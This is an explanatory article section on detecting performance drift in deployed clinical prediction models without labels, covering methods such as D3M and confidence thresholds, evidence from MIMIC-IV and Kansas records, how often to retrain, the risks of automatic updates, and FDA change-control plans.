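The simplest monitors test whether recent inputs differ from those in the training period by more than chance would explain. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) found that such tests worked best when a pretrained classifier first condensed the inputs. But the tests don't measure whether a change harms the model's performance. With 50,000 patients in each period, a rise in the share of women from 50% to 51% is more than three standard errors, so a test would flag it even though most models would hardly be affected. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same criticism, and Vela and colleagues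 also considered data drift a poor trigger for retraining.

*Importance weighting* estimates the score itself by giving more weight to old cases of the kinds that have become common. In the earlier airport example, weighting the model's old error rates for morning and evening flights by the new mix of flights gave its new error rate of 14%. The airport can calculate this before it knows any new outcomes, but only by assuming that evening flights are no harder to predict than before. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this assumption, that P(Y | X) stays the same, as common among methods that estimate performance without outcomes.

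Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence in its predictions. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) set a confidence threshold so that the share of validation cases above it matches the model's validation accuracy. If a model is 85% accurate on the validation data and 85% of its predictions on that data have a confidence above 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If only 78% of later predictions exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 78%. In their tests, this method's estimates were two to four times closer to the true accuracy than those of earlier methods. However, neural networks are often too confident on unfamiliar data, which makes such estimates too high. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li and Kamnitsas (2026) correct the confidence separately for each class,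 because an imbalance between common and rare classes makes the problem worse.

A third approach follows from underspecification. If many models fit the training data about equally well, growing disagreement among them on new cases suggests that the training data did not determine what to predict for such cases. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. It draws many variants of a model's last layer, all consistent with the training data, and records how often the variant that differs most from the model disagrees with it. Repeating this on batches of familiar data gives the normal range. D3M raises an alarm when the disagreement rate on a new batch is higher than on, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

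On tissue images from a new hospital, D3M detected the model's decline in 89% of trials with only ten images. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, detected it in 97%, and the other six methods in at most 42%. Disagreement wasn't always the better signal. On heart patients from different hospitals, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones detected the change in 98% of trials with 50 patients. D3M detected it in 69%, and its rate varied widely between runs.

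The same researchers trained a model on hospital patients from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tracked it over later six-month periods. Its performance barely fell, and D3M seldom raised an alarm. Competing methods raised more false alarms.

### What the inputs cannot reveal

All these monitors are blind to pure concept drift. Suppose a model's only input is a blood marker, and it predicts disease whenever the marker is present:

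Last year: 100 patients with the marker, 80 of them ill; 100 without it, 20 ill.

This year: 100 patients with the marker, 20 of them ill; 100 without it, 80 ill.

The model's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, but its inputs, predictions, confidence and any disagreement with other models are identical in both years. The share of patients who are ill also stays at one half.

A change in the inputs doesn't show how far the model's accuracy has fallen, either. In the earlier cough example, one person in ten had the disease, and someone with a cough had a 47% chance of having it. A model that picks the likelier answer classifies everyone as healthy and is wrong about 10% of people. Suppose the share of people with a cough then rises from 17% to 24%. This has two possible explanations, which the inputs alone can't distinguish. If the disease has spread and its symptoms are the same, one person in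 five now has it and the model's error rate is 20%. If coughs have become more common but each still implies a 47% chance of disease, the error rate is only 13%.

Garg and colleagues prove that even someone who knew the old data and the new inputs perfectly could work out a model's new accuracy only by making assumptions strong enough to leave one possible P(Y | X). Every accuracy estimate made without the new outcomes therefore depends on an assumption about the type of drift, whether stated or not.

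A modest sample of outcomes can replace these assumptions. If a model is 85% accurate, checking 400 recent cases measures its accuracy with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which is enough to detect most drops to 80%. This is practical where an expert can supply the answer early, for instance by reading a scan, but not where nobody can know the outcome for a year.

### Did drift measures track performance in real records?

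Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, looked for a link between changes in the data and model performance in MIMIC-IV, a public dataset from the Boston hospital that changed its record software in 2008. Using 239,246 admissions between 2008 and 2019, they grouped years with similar data. They then trained models on each year to predict deaths in hospital, tested them on every year, and grouped the years again by the models' performance.

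Both sortings split the years into an earlier and a later group, divided at about the time American hospitals switched from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes (ICD-9 to ICD-10). The two sortings matched more closely than expected by chance (P < 0.05) in 23 of 24 comparisons. Models did best on years from their own side of the switch. The share of patients who died hardly changed, so label shift wasn't the cause.

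Those 24 comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because they all cover the same twelve years and the same large event. The statistical test treats the years as unrelated, but neighbouring years resemble each other. If the data and the models' performance each had one break at a random point in the twelve years, the breaks would fall within a year of each other about a quarter of the time.

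The dates are also imprecise, because MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year range for each admission, and the year the researchers assigned may be off by one. They repeated the analysis with the three-year ranges and reached the same conclusions. They also analysed all the years together, so the study doesn't show that a monitor would have given a warning before the models declined.

Drift measures would almost certainly detect the coding switch. But in the Australian admission records, AUROC rose even though the inputs had clearly changed. An alarm about inputs is therefore a good reason to check outcomes before deciding whether to replace a model.

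### When to retrain, and on which data

Developers can retrain on a schedule or wait for a trigger. Suppose the harm an ageing model does each month grows by a dollars with every month of age, and retraining costs c dollars. Retraining every T months then costs, per month,

c/T + a·T/2

The combined monthly cost of retraining and harm is lowest when the model is retrained every T = √(2c/a) months, where c is the cost of retraining and a is how much the monthly harm grows each month. If retraining costs $90,000 and the monthly harm grows by $5,000 each month, the best interval is six months. But the formula assumes that the model gets worse at a steady rate, and a new record system can make it unreliable the day after a scheduled update.

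A trigger responds sooner to sudden change, but it also responds to noise. A monitor with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each monthly check will raise at least one false alarm in 46% of years without drift. A provider can update the model on a regular schedule and add a review after an alarm or an announced change in coding. More frequent updates don't always help. At the Australian hospital, retraining every three months did no better than retraining every six.

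The next choice is between recent data and plentiful data. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2022) studied this choice in *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift*, using records of 141,696 patients at the University of Kansas Medical Center. They trained a boosted-tree model on patients from 2010 and 2011 to predict kidney injury. For each year from 2012 to 2017, they compared it with a model fitted only to that year's patients.

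When the new model was trained on a quarter of the year's training patients, the old one predicted better up to 2014 and the new one from 2015. When it was trained on all of them, the new model predicted better every year. The most severe injuries affected only about 170 to 240 patients a year, and for these the two models performed similarly even with the full data. The number of recent outcomes therefore matters as much as the age of the old model.

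A third model did best throughout. It blended the new model's predictions with those of a version of the old model trained further on new patients. The size of its lead is uncertain, because the average gains reported for the full data imply that the old model beat the new one, contrary to the year-by-year results. The researchers also tested every model on patients from the same year as the new training data, so their results show how well each approach catches up, but not how long the updated model will last. Zhou and colleagues found that training on longer histories produced models that lasted longer on most of their medical datasets, so the best choice also depends on when the next update is due.

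### The risks of automatic updates

A system that retrains itself can learn from faulty data. Suppose a software error removes a blood test from every record for a month. A model retrained on that month's data will make its predictions without the test, and will continue to do so after engineers fix the error. Nguyen and colleagues list this kind of accidental contamination, along with leaks of private data, among the risks of continual retraining. A model's predictions can also change the outcomes on which it is later retrained. In the earlier hospital example, staff acted on each prediction, so successive versions could alternate between predictions of 40% and 20% for the same patients.

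An update can also change many of a model's answers without changing its overall accuracy. If the old and new versions are both 90% accurate but disagree on 10% of cases, one patient in ten gets a different answer, and staff who had learned when to distrust the old version have to learn this again for the new one.

To reduce these risks, a provider can run the new version silently beside the old one before switching. Reviewers need to check outcomes only where the two versions disagree, because only those cases affect the difference in accuracy. If the versions disagree on 10% of 1,000 patients, reviewers would check 100 patients instead of all 1,000. If the new version is right in 60 of those cases and the old one in 40, the new version is 2 percentage points more accurate, with a standard error of about 1 point, which is modest evidence for switching.

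### What regulators ask of providers

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI models that count as medical devices. A manufacturer that expects to update its model can submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers what to include. Once the agency has authorised a plan, changes that follow it don't need a further submission as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, which adds that the FDA's recommendations are nonbinding. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to tie each planned change to protocols for data, testing and monitoring, and to follow the plan exactly. Under such a plan,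 a manufacturer could retrain its model every six months, but it couldn't respond to an alarm with a change the plan didn't describe.

Separate FDA guidance covers the whole life of a device. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* reports that under this guidance, developers are expected to monitor performance after release for problems such as drift. An FDA agenda lists the final version as still to come. In October 2026, Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* reported that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

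The agency is still working out what that monitoring should involve. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes its request for comments on which measures, time frames and data sources to use. In August 2026 the agency issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that also raises the subject of monitoring (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that American and British regulators are still developing frameworks for these products.

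According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, December 2026), the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, but regulators have had no central way to track how they perform in use. Yesil reports that the FDA has signed a contract to develop one.
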